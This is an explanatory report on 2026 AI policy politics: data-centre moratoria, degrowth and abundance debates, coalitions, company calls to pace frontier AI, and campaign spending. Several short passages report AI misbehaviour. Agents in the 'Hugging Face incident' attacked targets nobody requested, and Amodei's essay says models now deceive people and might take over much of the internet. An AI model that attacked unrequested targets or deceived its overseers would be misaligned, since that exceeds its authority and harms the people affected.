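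The 18 estimates don't give an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks can overlap. One large cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. If each risk had exactly a 10 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. With overlap, it could be much lower.

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an unsigned blog post, cites a much lower figure that Nature covered in April. This needn't contradict the MIT study, because a researcher might see a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss and still not worry about the end of the world. The post also describes Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. Broadly, one sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that might escape control.

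MIT's experts rated how likely and severe the harms were, and judged who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Their answers don't show which policy they would choose. An expert who fears AI-assisted cyberattacks might want a pause, or might want defenders to get the best models sooner.

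## Degrowth, opposition to the abundance agenda, and data-centre moratoria

Some campaigners and politicians want to use opposition to local data centres to win public control over AI. Their critics often call them degrowthers. A few accept the label, but most want something other than degrowth.

### Two views of growth

Degrowth is the view that rich economies should reduce their use of energy and materials. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, one of its best-known advocates, wants a planned reduction that also narrows inequality and improves people's lives. Degrowthers distinguish this from a recession, which cuts output without a plan for who bears the loss. They doubt that cleaner technology alone can reduce consumption fast enough, because people often spend what they save through efficiency on consuming more.

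The abundance agenda starts from the opposite complaint, that rich countries build too little. The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson set it out in their 2025 book *Abundance*. They argue that zoning rules, environmental reviews and other procedures, many of which progressives introduced for good reasons, now stop the United States from building enough homes and clean energy. They want to fight climate change by replacing fossil fuels with far more clean power. The book opens with an imagined 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week and people share the profits from AI.

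Degrowthers and supporters of abundance disagree directly about data centres. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites a forecast that data centres will use about 20 per cent of American electricity by 2035, up from just under 6 per cent today. Many also need farmland, and water for cooling. Degrowthers see a large new demand from a country that they think already consumes too much, while supporters of abundance see a reason to build power stations and transmission lines faster. Supporters of abundance also complain that local groups use hearings and permits to block wind and solar farms, and residents now use many of the same procedures against data centres.

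### Critics of AI's expansion, in their own words

Michael Kwet, who wrote *Digital Degrowth*, describes his own position as degrowth. In an article for ZNetwork, a left-wing website, he plays down the environmental argument that most campaigners rely on. He cites forecasts that data centres will use about 3 per cent of the world's energy by 2035 and that AI will cause under 1 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. The first forecast is actually for electricity, which is a smaller total than energy.

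Kwet objects to data centres mainly because he considers them "neocolonial inequality machines". The United States has 4 per cent of the world's people and about a third of its wealth, and he argues that the planet could not support American tech salaries for everyone. He also blames large technology companies for helping oil production, industrial farming and fast fashion do damage more efficiently. He wants to abolish these companies and put the digital economy under social ownership. He considers a moratorium one of several "minor capitalist reforms" that would at best slow the companies down, though he doesn't tell people to stop asking for one.

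The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, opposes the abundance agenda but does not call for a smaller economy. It calls the agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI to justify expanding its energy needs". It argues that AI companies use up the available renewable power, and that politicians then use the shortage as a reason to burn more coal and gas. In April 2025, for example, President Trump cited demand from data centres as one reason for an order to expand coal mining.

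This shows that fossil fuel supporters can borrow the language of abundance, but not that Klein and Thompson agree with them. AI Now itself reports that the two want to cut American reliance on fossil fuels from 60 per cent to nearly zero. Its stronger point is that if data centres arrive before the clean power does, utilities will keep old plants running or build new gas plants, whatever Klein and Thompson recommend.

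Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez call their proposed moratorium on AI data centres "a reasonable pause" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In a February statement from his office, Sanders recalled that people had first seen the idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite". He listed land, water and electricity costs among his reasons, but gave more space to the loss of tens of millions of jobs and the danger that AI might escape human control. Ocasio-Cortez also cited surveillance and sexual deepfakes. Both want the public, not a few billionaires, to decide how AI develops, and neither asks Americans to consume less.

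### The March data-centre bill

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or server racks that draw a great deal of power, even if they never run AI.

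Existing data centres could keep operating, but replacing their old chips with new ones might count as a forbidden upgrade, because the bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks. This matters for frontier AI because companies can get much more computation from the same building and power supply by installing newer chips.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that together meet these conditions:

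| Subject | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release |
| Workers | Policies prevent job displacement, and the public shares the wealth AI companies generate |
| Household bills | New or upgraded data centres don't raise them |
| Environment | New or upgraded data centres don't worsen climate change or harm the environment |
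| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject a project |
| Public money and labour | Projects get no subsidies and create union jobs |

The condition on AI products is a form of licensing, so the bill would use a halt in construction to make Congress adopt a licensing law. The required approval applies before a product's release, so it would not cover internal deployment.

The laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so a president could not lift it by setting up an agency, whereas the pause in the later Sanders–Casar bill might be lifted that way. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next. The conditions therefore matter mainly as political demands. The text sets no fine for companies that build anyway, although the energy secretary could inspect sites and withhold future permits.

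A separate section would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. No country, including the United States, has such laws, so at first the ban would apply almost everywhere. The sponsors say it would stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a national moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But most lawmakers in both parties reject the idea, and Daly thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

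### Local and state halts

Towns and counties have gone much further than Congress. In March, Sanders' office counted more than 100 local moratoria. By October, Jefferson Public Radio reported that over 300 cities, towns and counties had bans or moratoria.

In February, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80, and the council unanimously rejected a data centre less than two weeks after residents learned of it. A dispute in Howell Township, Michigan, lasted months. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a September 2025 meeting there that ran past two in the morning, with over 100 people speaking against a billion-dollar project. The township adopted a six-month moratorium that November, and the developer later withdrew. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against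 a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later.

Maine almost became the first state to impose a moratorium. Its legislature passed a bill to halt permits for data centres above 20 megawatts until 1 November 2027 (TechRadar, *Maine becomes first US state to pass data centre construction ban*), but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the state will use the time to write environmental standards and will lift the pause when they are final. Applications that officials had already deemed complete can proceed. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) lists exceptions for hospitals,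 research centres and education.

Unlike the federal bill, the order has a clear purpose and an end date. It does not concern model safety. On the same day, Hochul announced a separate office to begin implementing the RAISE Act, New York's disclosure law for frontier AI.

The state legislature had already passed a wider moratorium, covering data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or request changes, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). A plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained that her order "kills good-paying union jobs", the kind of work the federal bill is meant to promote.

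By July, 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centres (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). By October, Texas also had a state-level moratorium, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks local disputes over energy projects and data centres, estimates that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of data-centre projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). About half of that was in the third quarter. Other trackers use different definitions.

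| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled after local opposition | 25 | Over $50 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancelled after local opposition | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
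| McLaren | July–September 2026 | Halted | Not given | $64 billion |

The Data Center Watch figures come from its *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The figure in the last row, from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), is half of Heatmap's estimate of about $130 billion for the same quarter. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that the firm Relae counted 16 projects stopped that quarter.

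News reports sometimes conflate delayed and cancelled projects. Jefferson Public Radio wrote that towns "stopped the construction" of $130 billion of AI infrastructure in the first quarter, but that total includes delays. Early in the year, delays were far more common than cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline was tracking nine cancelled projects, while more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 had been late.

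Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. The total could also overstate the effect on construction, because a developer may propose similar buildings in several counties and intend to build only one, and some projects might have failed for lack of money or power even without protests. Still, both Heatmap and Relae found that cancellations were rising. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

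The largest technology companies were expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion is not a share of that sum, because large data centres take years to build and the proposals include spending planned for after 2026. Electrical capacity gives a fairer comparison. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4 per cent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035, according to figures in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

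### The dispute over water

Opponents of data centres mention water most often. It came up in over 40 per cent of the disputes in Heatmap's review of 2025, ahead of energy use, power prices and noise, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township raised it.

Understanding AI considers the worry about water greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little compared with farms, factories and leisure. Kwet agrees, and puts their share of the world's freshwater consumption at 0.1 per cent. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that AI could consume up to 600 billion gallons by 2030. Even if all of that were consumed in the United States in a single year, it would equal only about two days of the country's freshwater withdrawals, based on official 2015 figures. This comparison slightly understates data centres' relative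 water use, because much of the water that other users withdraw returns to rivers, while water that evaporates in a cooling system doesn't.

Data centres can use a small share of the nation's water and still cause trouble in one town. Tom's Hardware also describes a data-centre project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months without residents' knowledge, until their water pressure dropped. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, roughly what 200 American households use, which would hardly affect a city's supply but might affect a small rural system. Sam Altman's claim that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond doesn't show how much a particular site will take from the local supply.

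Water use is therefore a weak reason for a national moratorium, but it can sometimes justify rejecting a particular site. Councils could require developers to publish their expected water use and to install cooling systems that recirculate water, though these often need more electricity.

Electricity bills are a better argument for national rules, because customers across a region can pay for new lines and power stations. But a government can deal with this without stopping construction. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If such a law worked, many opponents would lose one of their main reasons for wanting a halt.

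### Would fewer data centres slow frontier AI?

Local halts probably have little effect on frontier training, because developers can go elsewhere. Understanding AI describes a developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed one about 100 miles north. A commenter on the article doubted that the second project replaced the first, since it covered 1,800 acres instead of 120. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it could still affect the air and water of many of the same people. AI Now therefore favours a national moratorium, which developers couldn't avoid by crossing a county or state border.

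Companies facing a moratorium could still build data centres abroad. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was building a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed New York's order, warned that moratoria could push investment overseas, according to Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*.

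Frontier training also needs only a few very large sites. Training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips, which would need around 200 megawatts if each chip uses about two kilowatts, including cooling. The capacity cancelled in 2025 could have powered more than 20 such sites, but a company needs only one to train its next model. Most data centres are far smaller or do other work, and stopping the 27,000-square-foot one in New Brunswick can't have delayed any frontier model.

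A national moratorium that also covered upgrades would have a larger effect. Suppose a company normally doubles its computing power every year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range. Its effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. If the moratorium stopped all growth in computing power, that would fall to threefold, and the company would need about three years and three months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in two years.

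The true delay could be longer, because researchers with fewer chips would run fewer experiments. It could also be shorter at first, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training. Users would then notice the moratorium before the frontier laboratories did, because companies would raise prices or limit use.

The export ban would do more than the construction halt to prevent relocation, because without it a company could ship its chips to the Gulf and train there. Under the ban, even OpenAI's site in the Emirates might be unable to get new American hardware. But China could keep building with its own chips, and other countries would have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he would not "help hand the lead in AI to China". His objection is stronger against this bill than against a treaty, because the bill does not provide for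 China to stop at the same time or for inspectors to verify that it has. The bill would put pressure on other countries only by denying them American chips, which China is already trying to do without.

### The argument on the left

Socialists disagree about whether halting data-centre construction would give the public more control. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* argues that it would, calling a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control, rather than the goal itself. It describes the crowds at zoning meetings as the beginning of a working-class movement that crosses party lines.

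Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is supposed to stop. For example, blocking new data centres could make existing ones more valuable, and most of the largest belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. These companies could then charge smaller firms and universities more for computing power, or keep it for themselves. The article also criticises relying on "not in my backyard" politics, in which people obstruct projects near their homes.

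Pressure works only if the people under it can give campaigners what they want. A town can ask a developer for lower bills or less noise, but the developer can't pass a national licensing law. Congress could pass one if a national moratorium made the companies lobby for a settlement, but they might find it cheaper to lobby for the moratorium's repeal.

The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but warns that the bill's sponsors could divide the movement. Local coalitions include Republicans and farmers who care about wells, land, power bills and local control. The bill's language about redistributing wealth and protecting workers could make it look like "someone else's cause" to them. The article cites Florida governor Ron DeSantis's proposal to let communities limit construction, and a bipartisan moratorium effort in Michigan led by a Republican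 legislator.

This is a fair warning about tactics. A campaign focused only on wells and utility bills will unite more people, but it gives them no reason to continue once the developer withdraws, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI itself.

### The pro-growth reply

City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez "the degrowth duo". It cites rising wages in construction and Loudoun County, Virginia, where taxes on data centres cover almost the entire operating budget. A town that turns down data centres may lose such revenue, though few places could attract as many as Loudoun.

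City Journal mainly objects that nobody could meet the conditions for lifting the moratorium. AI could displace workers even if total employment grew, because people would still have to change jobs. If "affected" communities include every town on the same power grid, any of them might be able to veto a project. City Journal borrows Klein's term "everything-bagel liberalism", which means attaching so many good causes to a project that it never gets built.

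The objection fits the bill's text fairly well. A bill aimed only at safe AI would not need to settle union agreements, and each extra condition gives another group a reason to oppose lifting the halt. But City Journal treats the conditions as more binding than they are, since Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time. It also claims that the export ban applies specifically to the technology leaders whom the bill quotes, but the export section names no individuals.

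In *Regulate AI now—or else?*, James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, addresses his "pro-growth/progress/abundance" readers in a calmer tone. He accepts that the polls look bad for AI and that the pressure to regulate is real, but he also sees a case for keeping calm. He discusses advice from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, that supporters of technology should accept moderate rules now because a frightened public may demand worse ones later. Someone who wants faster building can follow that advice without contradiction, since a disclosure law or a safety test for frontier models doesn't stop anybody from building a power line.

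### Where "degrowth" fits

The label "degrowth" accurately describes people who want rich countries to use less energy and fewer materials overall, even if the energy is clean and the owners are popular. Only one of the positions below fits that description.

| | Wants lower total consumption in rich countries? | Would accept new data centres if |
|---|---|---|
| Kwet | Yes | The companies gave way to social ownership and global equality |
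| AI Now | Not as a stated aim | Binding public protections were in place |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Not as a stated aim | Congress met the bill's conditions |
| Most local opponents | No sign of it | They were somewhere else, or cost residents less |

Indirect evidence suggests that local opponents of data centres do not object to growth itself. Understanding AI relays a report that factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centres face almost no opposition. People who opposed growth would presumably object to those factories too. A factory also employs many more people than a data centre once it is running, which may explain why towns welcome factories but fight data centres.

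Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want unions to build data centres and the public to share the profits, so their argument is about who benefits from growth. Kwet criticises their plan because it leaves capitalism and American dominance in place. But City Journal's label has some basis in the bill's possible effects. Almost any large building uses energy and disturbs some land, so a strict reading of the condition that data centres must not "harm the environment" could rule out nearly all of them. If Congress enacted the moratorium but could not agree on how to end it, the United States would stop expanding its computing capacity indefinitely, even though the sponsors had asked only for a pause.

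## Alliances and opponents: safety groups, companies, populists and parties

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez probably attached so many conditions to their data-centre moratorium to win support from several movements. Understanding AI says the bill could unite people who fear extinction, job losses or a data centre near their homes. These groups agree that AI companies have too much freedom, but they want different things from a halt. The table's last column is a judgement based on what each group has asked for.

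| Group | Main fear | What it asks for | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | AI that escapes human control and kills people | A halt to frontier development, often on condition that rivals stop too | Good evidence that developers can control stronger models |
| Unions | Lost jobs, lower pay and surveillance at work | Limits on how employers use AI | Enforceable contracts and a share of the gains |
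| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm teenagers | Safer products | A strict law on products that children use |
| Populist right | Lost jobs, higher bills and powerful technology companies | Liability for developers and local control of data centres | Penalties that companies can't ignore |
| Religious groups | Harm to human dignity and work | Development that follows moral principles | Hard to say, because moral principles don't translate into a technical test |

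Some of these people have already signed the same documents. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, as did Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Signing commits them to very little, and the groups have found it harder to cooperate when they have had to share a stage or choose a candidate.

### London and San Francisco

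On 28 February 2026 the safety group PauseAI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug held a joint protest in London. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He didn't want to support the general hostility to big technology companies that he heard there, and he felt that Pull the Plug was not cooperating with PauseAI. This is one man's account, but any joint campaign risks annoying some of its supporters with speeches against technology companies that please others.

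About 200 people joined the "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco on 21 March. Understanding AI calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier ones had drawn about 25 people. The month before, more people had attended a council meeting about a single data centre in New Brunswick.

The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, chose a narrow demand: that each company agree to pause if all the others do. He had made the same demand in September 2025, when he and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. Google did not agree. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that every other company joined, and he answered, "I think so."

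In San Francisco, Trazzi aimed his appeal at Anthropic's employees, many of whom had joined because they expected the company to be careful. A conditional pause is easy for them to support because Anthropic would not have to stop while any rival continued. Trazzi also did not specify what would stop, who would check or when work could resume, which helped him attract people who might have disagreed about these details. Several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, though most people the reporter met were mainly worried about AI taking over the world.

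### What unions and child-safety groups want

Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Safety campaigners are worried because AI is improving so fast, but many of these people think companies exaggerate its progress, so warnings that it might destroy humanity sound to them like advertising.

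Unions can also limit AI in a more familiar way, through contracts. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, studios agreed not to use generative AI to replace writers, and actors won control over digital copies of themselves. Neither agreement requires anyone to stop training a model. Merchant doubts that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could say clearly what AI policy the federation wants.

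Groups cooperate more easily on a specific bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, though the bill addressed catastrophic risk, not actors' jobs.

Child safety attracts the widest support. It comes first in the White House's proposed AI framework, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, calls it the most immediate priority. Hawley has also introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm, and worked with the Democrat Mark Warner on another to track job losses. When reporters asked him about the data-centre moratorium, he said its sponsors were responding to "the real concern people have", but he did not endorse it. A politician like Hawley could vote for liability, job reports and child protection without supporting a pause.

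### Rival candidates in the primaries

Safety donors and the Sanders left also supported different candidates in Democratic primaries. Public First, a political funding network that favours stricter AI rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, sided with the safety donors in all the contests below.

| Contest | Candidate Public First supported | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina primary, March | Representative Valerie Foushee, with over $1.6 million | Nida Allam, whom Sanders endorsed | Foushee won narrowly |
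| Manhattan primary, June | Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, with $15 million | $8 million from an industry network | Bores lost |
| San Francisco, June and November | Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, with $3 million | Saikat Chakrabarti and Connie Chan | Wiener won |

Chakrabarti, once Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, was eliminated in the first round of the San Francisco House race. With about half the votes counted, he had 15 per cent, against 41 for Wiener and 29 for Chan (SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot*, 2026). Unions backed Chan, as did Nancy Pelosi, who was retiring from the seat. Chan conceded the day after the November election (Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). With 57 per cent of votes counted, Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 (KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie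 Chan in California's District 11 race*).

These results show that the alliance isn't yet strong enough to influence whom its members support. They don't show that voters preferred safety campaigners' ideas to the left's, because the candidates also differed on many local matters. Wiener, the best-known legislator on AI risk, is also a leading advocate of building more homes and clean energy, which puts him closer to the abundance agenda than to the campaign against data centres.

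### Why companies ask to be slowed

In a report published on 4 June, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic argued that people were doing less at every step of AI development, and that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier work (Channels TV). Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

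Anthropic wanted leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. It did not offer to stop alone, but that is consistent with a sincere fear of the AI race.

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar argument in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

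The signatories' personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down, according to Business Standard. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the pacing tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing them before the government got involved. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI development, but it is hard to tell from them when those insiders would use it.

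In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and asked for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

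Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act independently well enough to be worth studying. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show these behaviours, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. His view is close to Bostrom's advice to slow down late, when safety researchers have something useful to examine.

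Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier development, and promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Amodei has not said whether he would welcome an indefinite pause if everyone joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to answer, because Amodei gives several reasons for opposing a pause. A verified treaty would remove his objection if he mainly fears that China would continue, but even a perfect treaty would not change his mind if he mainly wants the benefits of AI and trusts companies to build it safely.

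### Are the companies serving themselves?

Anthropic's critics think its warnings are good for business. On 1 June, three days before it published its report, the company filed confidentially to list its shares. A week earlier, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It released Fable 5 five days after the report. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the figures Anthropic used to show danger also showed investors how advanced its technology was.

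David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open models. Altman called the company's approach "fear-based marketing" before he himself endorsed pacing. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead or slow its rivals to catch up.

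The timing alone proves little. Amodei has warned about AI for years, and a company growing this quickly is nearly always raising money or releasing something. The June proposal would also have been a poor way to hold back rivals, since it would take effect only after the United States and China had agreed on inspections.

Lobbying is better evidence, because it shows what a company asks for when legislators are ready to write a law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI praised Amodei's November essay but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions" (Common Dreams (2026)). He argued that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, its own October draft, which did none of the sensible things the essay described. He concluded that the company's lobbying was consistent with wanting to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little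 democratic oversight as possible.

Bullock had been milder in October, when he thought Anthropic might have had a respectable reason to limit the government's shutdown powers, since a president could abuse them against a company he disliked (thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic's experience with the Trump administration makes that worry easy to understand, but the worry does not explain why the draft also displaced state laws while giving federal officials almost no power to write new rules.

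Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft translated existing proposals into legal language and left out provisions the company would eventually like in law. He said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to draft, and promised to revise the section on state laws (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in a year on promoting data-centre development in California.

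Some of Anthropic's choices have lost it money or allies. In February it refused to let the Pentagon drop two restrictions on Claude, which barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company said in its lawsuit that the Pentagon's response would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In June 2025 Amodei had publicly opposed a Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). That plan would have spared Anthropic the state laws it now has to obey.

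The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, but that principle was unrelated to the pace of development. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is more relevant. The company risked the delay just as it became answerable to public shareholders, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

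The proposed waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than most companies. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A developer whose models contribute little to its own research would lose less from a rule against using them. However, a rule that slows every company also helps the leading one stay ahead.

A reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, so that rivals will copy those practices. If safety attracts staff and customers, a company can both believe in it and benefit from it, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work by looking at what safety costs the company.

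They can examine the rules instead. Bullock suggests that legislators write a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and ask Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues in The Tribune that the government itself should call for the slowdown, which would remove the suspicion that companies designed it for their own benefit. That would help only if the companies did not then write the details of the slowdown.

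### The opposition

President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). After the midterms he declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence and wrote that "only foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings. The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so this doesn't necessarily mean he wants machines far beyond human ability, but it suggests he would veto a law to stop them.

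Fear of China unites many of the opponents, and some supporters of a slowdown share it. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The White House shares this fear but draws the opposite conclusion. The China argument worked poorly in the midterms. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that "beat China" did not resonate in the places where her party needed it to.

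Advocates of open models object to rules that require developers to be able to withdraw a model. Developers can't recall published weights, so such rules prohibit open release above the threshold, even if nobody intended that. Small developers may also lack the money for evaluators and lawyers. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" warned against future controls that favour a handful of large companies. Exempting open models would solve the problem for their developers but leave the public exposed to the models that are hardest to control.

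Other critics think the danger is too remote to justify a pause. Gary Marcus, a longtime skeptic of claims about AI, called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because it presented faster programming under human supervision as evidence that AI might soon improve itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that today's language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. If they are right, a pause would delay useful products for little gain in safety.

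### Two networks of political money

AI companies and investors paid for campaigns on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants a single light federal framework instead of different state laws. Public First wants stricter oversight. The figures come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

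| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its fund Public First Action |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

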